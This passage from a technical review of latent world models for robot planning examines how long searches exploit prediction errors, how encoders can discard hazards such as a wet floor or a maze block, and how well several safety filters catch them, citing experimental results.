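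Any apparent gain depends on a correlation between the hazard and something in the latent. A safety filter could in principle learn that an unusually empty aisle is often wet, but only from recordings that include enough such aisles. In their maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions. The resulting limit on missed hazards holds only if the hazards met in use resemble those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave for future work the extension of this limit to actions proposed by a planner.

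### What long searches find in learned models

Several experiments from 2026 show planners selecting for errors in learned world models. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM on DINO-WM in a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall. They carried out the current best plan after every search round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

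In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8%, so a long search is not always harmful.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism by treating a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error. If N plans are equally good in reality and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by an average of at most σ√(2 ln N). That is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. An unseen hazard is also an error, since the predicted cost of the mopped aisle is 200 minutes too low, but it isn't normally distributed, so this bound doesn't apply to it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that the problem arises whenever a search concentrates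 on model errors that are rare in the training data, whatever the search method.

Choosing among a few realistic plans seems much safer than searching freely. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) improved plans for a simulated four-legged robot by following the gradient of the predicted error. The first 10 steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, even though the predicted error kept falling. The correlation between the model's ranking and the real ranking was 0.41 for action sequences from the training recordings, but −0.03 for plans produced by this long search. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a world model choose among only eight actions proposed by a separate control policy, and success rose from 65% to 77%. A short list drawn from ordinary behaviour can still include a route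 down the mopped aisle, but less often than a search through thousands of plans.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that refining sampled plans with gradients exploited the model more than sampling alone. The paper compared each plan's predicted return with the return it actually earned. For ten-step plans, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for every planner.

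### Prediction errors and discarded variables

These experiments show that search can select for errors, but most of the errors they examine are ordinary prediction failures. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the wall task to wrong position labels. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. After they retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%, and the final plan failed on only 5% of the problems solved earlier.

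Jia and colleagues separated the encoder's errors from the predictor's more directly. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, they calculated the planner's cost from the image that the simulator actually reached and then from the model's prediction of that image. The cost ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when calculated from real outcomes and 54% of the time when calculated from predictions, where chance is 50%. The latents of real images therefore held the information needed to distinguish success from failure, and the predictor introduced the error. This test covers goals that the planner can represent, so it provides no evidence about harm that the latent omits.

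Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted latents, and penalised plans when the inferred actions differed from the planned ones. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Penalising disagreement among five predictors instead raised it to 61%. Neither penalty would keep the robot out of the mopped aisle, because the predicted motion there matches the planned actions, and the predictors would agree, having all been trained on many empty aisles.

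The maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues comes closest to isolating a discarded variable, because the planner's latent omits a block that the camera shows. Without a filter, the ball hit the block in 11% of episodes. In 41 of the 150 episodes, the block stood between the start and the goal, so progress towards the goal led into it. As in the mopped aisle, the plan that looks best is dangerous because of something the latent omits. But the experiment does not compare how often the ball hits the block under planning and under random actions, so it can't show how much planning added to the risk. None of these experiments separates the effect of search on discarded variables from its effect on ordinary prediction errors.

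A filter on the same latent accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within the sampling error of its 2% limit, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. It met the limit mainly by rejecting actions that led into walls, which it could detect. If a planner steers towards block hazards, the 15.3% figure predicts the accident rate better than the 1.8% figure.

### A burst pipe on a dry day

Changed conditions can raise the rate of an unseen hazard without any search. Suppose the hall floor gets wet only in rain, because visitors carry water in, and the latent records rain on the windows. It rains during 5% of crossings, and the floor is wet in a fifth of those. The robot takes the detour whenever it rains. This adds an average of 0.05 minutes per crossing, and the robot never slips, even though its encoder discards gloss.

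If a pipe bursts on a dry day, the latent shows no rain, so the robot drives onto the water. It does this on every crossing until somebody stops it or the weather changes.

More recordings from before the burst would not have prevented this. If the floor was dry in all 600 recorded crossings without rain, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of a wet floor in such a crossing is below 0.5%, low enough to justify driving straight. The calculation assumes that future crossings happen under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Six million dry crossings would lower the estimate but provide no information about a source of water that wasn't active during the recordings.

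Rain is no longer a reliable sign of water once the water has another source, but slipping wheels still indicate water after the burst, because that link depends on the tyres and the floor. The redundancy reply is therefore less vulnerable to such changes than the correlation reply, because it relies on signs that the hazard itself produces. However, an encoder may fail to recognise those signs in unfamiliar conditions.

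### Unfamiliar scenes with familiar latents

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks and studied where its predictions went wrong. One kind of error occurs before the model predicts anything. When the encoder and decoder reproduce an unfamiliar maze, they can put the agent and the goal in the right places but substitute the walls of a maze from the training data, so the predictor works from the wrong walls.

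A probe tested on familiar mazes would recover the walls from such an encoder's representations, but the encoder loses the difference between a new layout and an old one. Its fibres, the sets of inputs it maps to the same representation, can thus be small in the training conditions and large outside them. An engineer who checks the encoder only on recordings like the training data will miss this loss.

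Hansen and Wang attribute these errors mainly to gaps in the training data. They adapted their model to new environments with as few as 50 recorded trajectories. This is encouraging for a robot that moves to another building, but when a pipe bursts, there is no time to record trajectories before the robot has to act.

Predictions can also drift back towards familiar situations. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent state-space models, the type of world model used in the Dreamer family, on four simulated movement tasks. They started predictions from unfamiliar states and measured the disagreement among five networks trained to predict the next latent. As predictions ran on, the latents often moved towards well-known regions, and the disagreement fell even though the predicted states still differed from the true ones. When those regions also had high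 reward, the predicted returns were too high. *Biased Dreams* presents its plots of this drift as observations, not definitive findings.

These experiments change whole scenes or starting states. None of them breaks the correlation between a variable the encoder discards and one it retains, then measures how many more hazards a filter accepts. The burst pipe example is therefore still an argument about what can happen, supported by evidence that encoders and predictors may treat new conditions as old ones.

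### A filter that avoids the unfamiliar

A safety filter can guard against hazards it doesn't recognise by detecting when its world model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter called UNISafe that does this. Several networks learn to predict the next latent from the current one and the action. Their predictions tend to agree where training data was plentiful and differ elsewhere. The filter treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, and its backup policy learns to avoid such situations as it would a known hazard. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using familiar recordings, so that few of those recordings exceed it.

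In a test of the UNISafe filter, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of trials that ended with the task unfinished rose from 1% to 8%.

In a test with a simulated car whose training data never included the dangerous region, the disagreement measure distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for a detector based only on how unusual the latent was. Seo and colleagues explain that a model often predicts a familiar latent even when the situation is new, so the filter has to evaluate the latent and action together. They also warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar regions, and they assume that no unknown disturbances or visual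 distractions appear during operation.

### A filter that reacts to its own errors

Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, therefore use the error that the robot can observe. After each action, their filter compares the predicted latent ẑ with the latent of the new image. Recent errors determine a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter rates the next action by the worst safety score within that radius:

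V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

The filter interferes little when predictions have been accurate because q is small, but poor predictions increase q and make the backup take over sooner.

In the main illustration, a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe monitors disagreement, which hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car clear of the obstacle.

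UNISafe and the filter that reacts to errors detect partly different problems. On a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, both prevented many failures in which a sudden jerk would have thrown the tomato out. When the world model received delayed images, the best of the other filters, including UNISafe, rescued 50% fewer failing runs than the filter that reacts to errors. In a simulated task with altered timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled the arm before the task was finished.

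### Why a lost variable may trigger neither

Both filters work from latents and actions, so a variable that the encoder has dropped can reach them only through its effects. Mootz and colleagues measured how complete this loss can be. They built 600 pairs of maze scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The median distance between the two latents of a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between the latents of hazard scenes from different pairs. Their ordinary latent filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

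Networks that predict the next latent would also receive nearly the same input in both scenes. If the scene without the danger is familiar, their predictions will agree, and UNISafe's measure will stay low. The observed prediction error also stays low, since the block doesn't affect the ball until they touch. The error can rise only at the collision the filter was meant to prevent. Mootz and colleagues proved that the error can stay at zero throughout if the harm changes nothing in the latent.

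A filter that adapts to its errors can even become less conservative before such an accident. Cao and Bansal's filter starts with the maximum radius and shrinks it as accurate predictions accumulate. So a robot that has crossed a dry hall correctly several hundred times approaches the water from the burst pipe with little extra caution.

### When the alarm comes in time

The slippery zone shows how an unseen variable can still be detected through its effect on motion. The lack of grip changed the car's motion, the latent recorded that change, and the car was still far enough from the obstacle to turn. Cao and Bansal did not test whether their encoder ignored a visible sign of the zone, so the experiment concerns dynamics missing from training rather than a variable known to be lost. But the alarm would work in the same way for a lost variable with the same effect.

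The delivery robot needs the same kind of margin. Suppose water from the burst pipe has spread towards a staircase. The robot enters the water at 1.5 metres per second, and its small steering corrections make the wheels slip at once. If the filter needs 0.3 seconds to raise the alarm, the robot travels 0.45 metres before braking and, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, another 1.15 metres before stopping. This total of 1.6 metres is short enough if the water begins 3 metres before the stairs, even though the robot's encoder never registered the gloss. If the water begins only 1 metre before them, the robot falls despite the correct alarm. A planner that shortens the route by passing close to the stairs uses up this margin, and its predicted cost does not include the loss.

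## Whether training can keep what safety needs

A robot that recognises water by its gloss can brake before reaching the water, instead of waiting for its wheels to slip. Its encoder has to drop some of what the camera records, but engineers can use the training loss to influence what it drops. Toso and colleagues show how a standard loss can let an encoder drop a variable that a controller needs. They also show how an extra loss term can preserve that variable, although the same term did not preserve information about an obstacle in plain view.

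### Losing the direction in which a system falls

Their smallest example has two variables and one action a. Along its natural directions, each step changes the variables as follows:

xᵤ → 1.25xᵤ + a

xₛ → 0.85xₛ + 0.6a

Without any action, xᵤ grows by a quarter at each step and xₛ shrinks. As in the general construction, an encoder that outputs only a rescaled xₛ can minimise both the prediction error and SIGReg if xₛ is Gaussian. Yet a disturbance of 0.01 in xᵤ can grow to more than 1 in 21 steps without changing the latent.

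No controller that relies on this latent can correct the disturbance, because it would take the same actions whatever the value of xᵤ. More generally, Toso and colleagues prove that if a linear system could be stabilised with full information, a controller can stabilise it from its latents if and only if they reveal, over time, every direction that doesn't decay by itself.

An unstable direction can be easy to overlook in recordings. In this example, the starting states varied 30 times as much along the stable direction as along the unstable one. Toso and colleagues consider this realistic, because a policy that avoids failure rarely produces large deviations along the unstable direction.

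### Recovering actions from their results

The extra term is a form of inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to recover actions from latents. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) explains how this differs from ordinary prediction, using the example of two actions that lead from the same state to different outcomes. If the encoder maps both outcomes to the same latent, a predictor can still be exactly right by outputting that latent. But the inverse network receives identical inputs for both actions, so it must output the same value for both. If the actions are +1 and −1 and equally common, its mean squared error is at least 1.

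Checking one step at a time is not always enough. In the two-variable example, an encoder that keeps only xₛ still reveals the action, because a = (xₛ′ − 0.85xₛ)/0.6, where xₛ′ is the next value. Toso and colleagues therefore require the network to recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latents. After two steps, xₛ has become

0.7225xₛ + 0.51a₁ + 0.6a₂.

This gives one equation for two unknown actions, so the loss can't reach zero. If the latent also contains xᵤ, the network has a second equation and can solve for both actions.

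They prove that this works for any linear system if the recorded actions vary enough. If the encoder lost a direction that some sequence of H actions can reach, adding that sequence to the recorded one would change the final state but not the final latent, so no network could tell the two sequences apart. An endpoint loss of exactly zero therefore means the encoder has kept every direction the actions can reach within H steps. Under further conditions, the directions that actions affect most strongly also line up with the unstable directions as H grows, because disturbances along unstable directions keep growing.

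The guarantee requires the latent to have at least as many numbers as the action sequence has values. In the test of the two-variable system, the latent had only one number, so the theorem did not guarantee that it would keep the unstable direction. The latent trained with the endpoint loss still aligned with that direction, while the one trained with SIGReg was misaligned.

### Balancing a pole and walking

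Toso and colleagues then trained models on images of a simulated cart and pole, and ran ten trials with each of several controllers. One controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), approximates the predictor with a linear model near the upright position and derives a fixed feedback rule from it. LQR failed every trial with models trained on prediction and SIGReg, but succeeded in every trial with a model trained on prediction and the endpoint loss.

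However, with frequent replanning, a CEM planner balanced the pole in every trial with both kinds of model. The SIGReg latents therefore still contained enough information to balance the pole. Their encoder received the exact positions and speeds of the cart and pole along with the images. LQR's failure shows that the models had learned poor dynamics near the upright position, a milder fault than the complete loss in the linear construction.

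The difference was larger for a simulated two-legged walker. It moved forward 9.15 metres on average when planning used the endpoint-loss model, 0.06 and 0.66 metres with two models trained with SIGReg, and 14.43 metres with the true simulator. The extra loss mattered little in a maze where a ball has no unstable directions. CEM reached the goal there in 90% of trials with SIGReg and in 90% or 100% with inverse-dynamics losses, depending on the loss.

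Engineers who use a frozen image encoder can apply the endpoint loss only to a small network on top of it. With this setup, LQR had a 100% success rate on one encoder, iBOT, but failed completely on DINOv2. Toso and colleagues point out that the added network can't recover what the frozen encoder has discarded, but their measurements suggest another cause for DINOv2's failure. It may have been too sensitive for this controller rather than too invariant. When the cart and pole moved slightly, iBOT's latents moved about as far as the physical state, while DINOv2's moved 22 to 26 times as far.

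### A block that no action moves

A safe robot also has to notice things that its actions don't move. To test this, Mootz and colleagues added a block to the U-shaped maze used by Toso and colleagues, placing it in one of the seven open cells in each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images, 64 pixels wide, and the ball's position and velocity. The block is clearly visible in the images but isn't included in the position and velocity measurements.

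An action is five pushes on the ball. It counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The recordings contain 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the actions are hazards.

The planner's encoder learned from next-latent prediction and the endpoint inverse-dynamics loss, and it discarded information about the block. A likely reason is that keeping this information would have done little to reduce either loss. The network can infer most pushes from the ball's position and velocity, which the encoder receives as numbers, and the block affects the ball's motion only when they touch.

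Whether a latent keeps information about the block is tested on 600 pairs of scenes, drawn at random from 1,794 candidates. The two scenes in a pair differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the dangerous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels. The first leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on the planner's latent. The second adds label prediction to the world model's training, so the planner and filter share a latent shaped partly by the labels. The third also leaves the world model unchanged, but trains a separate, smaller encoder on the labels. This encoder takes the original images as input, so it can recover information that the planner's encoder dropped.

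The comparison on recorded data used the same kind of classifier for each latent, with a threshold intended to accept at most 2% of hazards. The planner was always the same. The overlap is again the fraction of safe actions that fall in the same cell as a hazard.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
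| Scene pairs separated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Goals reached with the planner | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The filter that used the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the others, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. Its advantage was largest under strict limits. When the filters could accept only 0.2% of hazards, it rejected 28% of safe actions, compared with 67% for the filter that used the planner latent. When they could accept 20%, all three rejected about 4% of safe actions, because a filter could miss many block hazards and still meet the limit.

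The scene pairs are stronger evidence about the block than the overlap, which depends on the size of the cells. The average cell held more than 100 recorded actions, and doubling the number of latent cells reduced the overlap from about 0.96 to 0.85 for the planner latent and from about 0.45 to 0.37 for the safety latent. Testing whether a filter separates the scene pairs doesn't depend on cell size.

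Filters also have to be judged on both collisions avoided and goals reached. Without a filter, 48% of episodes ended in a collision. With the filter on the safety latent, about 7% did, mostly with walls, compared with about 4% for the planner latent and 1% for the jointly trained latent. The two more restrictive filters avoided collisions partly by stopping the ball before it reached its goal, which happened in more than 60% of episodes with a reachable goal.

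### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The results come from one environment and one world model. The planner latent and the jointly trained latent each come from a single training run, and Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for the label loss. A larger weight might have made the joint design keep the block. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and an additional target, the time needed to brake, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the encoders.

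Better access to the relevant variables only partly explains the lower refusal rate. The same small classifier refused 16% of safe actions when it received the safety latent but 26% when it received the exact positions of the ball and block, so the safety encoder evidently also arranged the information in a way that made the classifier's task easier.

The finding about the planner latent is much firmer, because the two scenes in each pair were almost indistinguishable in that latent. So a loss that is proven, under ideal conditions, to preserve everything actions can affect can still leave out an obstacle that actions can't affect.

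### What each loss preserves

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) tested a one-step inverse-dynamics loss on simple drawings. In one test, actions moved one dot while another moved at random, and the encoder ignored the random dot. In another, actions moved a triangle while its orientation changed at random. A decoder that redrew the triangle from the latent produced a blur averaged over orientations. When actions also controlled the rotation, the redrawn triangle was sharp.

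The paper acknowledges that the encoder may discard information that other tasks need, but calls this "a feature rather than a bug". The planning results partly support that view. With this loss, a simulated robot arm moved a cube successfully in 84% of trials, compared with 59% with SIGReg. But the loss treats a dot that moves by itself the same way whether it represents a speck of dust or a pedestrian.

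Pendharkar compared losses more systematically by varying whether actions changed the corner bit and whether the bit affected the reward. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recovered the bit, where 0.50 is chance.

| Training loss | Controllable, affects reward | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, affects reward | Uncontrollable, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
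| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Reconstruction always kept the bit, even when it was irrelevant. Adding the reward made the encoder keep the bit exactly when it affected the reward, whether or not actions could change it. With an inverse-dynamics loss and random actions, accuracy for an uncontrollable bit that affected the reward was only 0.52.

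That last figure rose to 1.00 when the recorded actions usually responded correctly to the bit. The network could then infer the action from the bit, so training rewarded the encoder for keeping it. This suggests that recordings of a careful driver might train an encoder to represent obstacles, because the driver reacts to them. But if the car's motion already reveals the steering, training no longer rewards this, because the network can recover the action without the obstacle.

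The pattern also fits the SLIM benchmark, where an inverse-dynamics loss recovered objects that the disc could push, and the tests where predicting touch readings preserved stiffness. In each case, training preserved the quantities that the loss required the model to recover, or closely related ones. An engineer who chooses a loss therefore also chooses which hazards the encoder is likely to keep, even if the loss has no term for safety.

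### Why predicting present harm is not enough

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that, even with ideal training, a representation trained to recover actions doesn't always preserve what the best policy needs, and that training it to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't fix this.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction where one turning leads to a staircase and the other to a corridor. The staircase is on the left in some buildings and on the right in others. No harm occurs before the robot turns, so the immediate reward is the same in both cases. An encoder can merge the two starting states and still encode, after the turn, which way the robot went and whether it fell. Both losses are then at their minimum, but the robot can't choose the safe turning. The labels in the maze avoid this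 problem because they record what happens after each action, including the braking.

Rakelly and colleagues also prove that maximising the information that the current latent and action provide about the next latent preserves enough for every reward that depends on the state. Each additional predictable variable can increase this information, so this objective, unlike SIGReg, rewards the encoder for keeping more of them. Under the ideal objective, the encoder would keep a block that stands still, but also predictable scenery that defenders of invariance want it to discard, such as the wood grain in the golf game.

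### Hazards that nobody has labelled

The maze labels record whether the ball touched something, without naming the block, so the encoder could learn to detect the block from examples of harm. An engineer who labels outcomes this way, instead of listing important objects, doesn't have to predict that a chain across a loading bay will matter. But the recordings have to include robots hitting the chain or, if a simulator can calculate them, actions that would have led to a collision.

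Such examples are easy to collect in a simulated maze but hard to collect in a warehouse. The safety encoder learned from 96,000 recorded actions. If a cause of harm affected one action in 10,000, those recordings would contain about ten examples of it. They would contain none if the cause first appeared after training, as the burst pipe did.

Pendharkar found that a small amount of labelling can be enough. When 2% of the recorded steps had a reward label, the probe recovered the important bit with 77% accuracy, and with 5% it recovered the bit perfectly. But the bit took each value half the time, so labelling 2% of 20,000 steps gave about 200 labels for each value. If the dangerous value occurred in 1% of steps, 400 random labels would include about four dangerous examples. Engineers would have to search for dangerous cases instead of labelling at random.

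An encoder trained only on known harms can also leave out the variable that causes a new one. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that latents shaped by reward may not preserve what a model needs for a new task. A separate safety encoder makes this easier to fix, because engineers can retrain it on stored images without changing the planner, but someone still has to discover the new hazard first, perhaps through an accident.

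### Constraints chosen after training

A user may recognise a hazard that the engineers didn't anticipate. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter that accepts a new constraint while the robot is in use. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets in a certain part of a table. The filter encodes the image and steers the robot away from states whose latents are too similar to the image's.

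Raw similarity between latents worked poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network, the projector, to make similarity reflect distances that matter for the task. For the table, they trained it on labelled object positions. They then used recorded examples to set how similar a state could be to a constraint image before it counted as a failure. They trained the filter with images from the recordings as possible constraints, so it didn't need retraining for each new constraint.

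In a simulated driving task, the adaptable filter kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed constraint. Without the projector, the figure was 83.6%. On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, the adaptable filter detected a forbidden region between two familiar ones that three fixed filters missed.

A constraint image helps when the latent contains the relevant difference but nobody knew during training that it would be dangerous. It can't restore a variable that the encoder discards, because the image passes through the same encoder. If a user of the maze model supplied an image with the ball beside the block, the latent would be almost the same as for an image with the ball in the same place and the block elsewhere. Depending on the threshold, the filter would either avoid that place wherever the block was or fail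 to avoid the block.

The projector can discard variables too. In the driving task, it learned from distances between positions and omitted the car's heading. When the filter used only the projected latents, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4%. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by giving the filter the original latents and using the projected ones only to measure similarity. They also limit their claims to constraint images that the world model saw in training, so the method has not been tested on wholly new objects.

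### Checking an encoder before use

Task success is a weak test of whether an encoder keeps what safety needs. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a stricter standard called faithfulness. Different states must have different latents, and the predicted next latent must match the encoding of the actual next state. A model that met the first condition would have no contaminated fibres.

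One study tested three kinds of world model on simple control tasks, including a pendulum and a cart and pole. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their predicted latents soon diverged from the latents of the real outcomes. None of the models was faithful. Probes generally recovered positions well but velocities less well, especially from models trained on images.

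Their two measurements detect different faults. Comparing predicted and real latents can reveal bad dynamics, but it can miss a variable that the latent has dropped, as with the overheating battery. A probe can reveal that the block is missing from a latent, but only if someone has recorded the block's position. An engineer who suspects a particular hazard can use scene pairs as a simpler check. For the loading bay, the engineer could photograph the same view with the chain hooked and unhooked and compare the latents before the robot drives anywhere.

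### Information that a planner doesn't use

Even if the latents differ, the robot may not act on the difference. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied a version of LeWorldModel in a simple two-room environment. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from the latent almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), but the planner reached only 26% of distant goals.

The fault was in the planner's score, the squared distance to the goal's latent. This distance hardly rose once the agent was more than about 80 units from the goal and fell slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could improve a plan's score. Singh replaced this score with the distance between decoded positions, and success rose to 88%. Using a score trained to estimate how many steps apart two images were raised success to 98%, without changing the encoder or predictor. The learned score was also about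 24% higher for a point on the other side of the dividing wall than for an equally distant point in the same room.

The study covers one environment and one training run per model. On the original developers' version of the model, the learned score's error was 74% higher for predicted latents than for latents of real images. Training the score on predicted latents as well reduced the difference to 11%. A hazard classifier trained only on real images could fail in the same way when a safety filter uses it to judge predicted outcomes, even if the encoder kept the information about the hazard.

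An engineer has to test the decision as well as the latent. In the jointly trained maze model, the latents of the two scenes in a pair were typically about 1% as far apart as those of hazard scenes from different pairs. The latent therefore kept some information about the block, but the filter still gave the wrong answer for at least one scene in 90% of the pairs.
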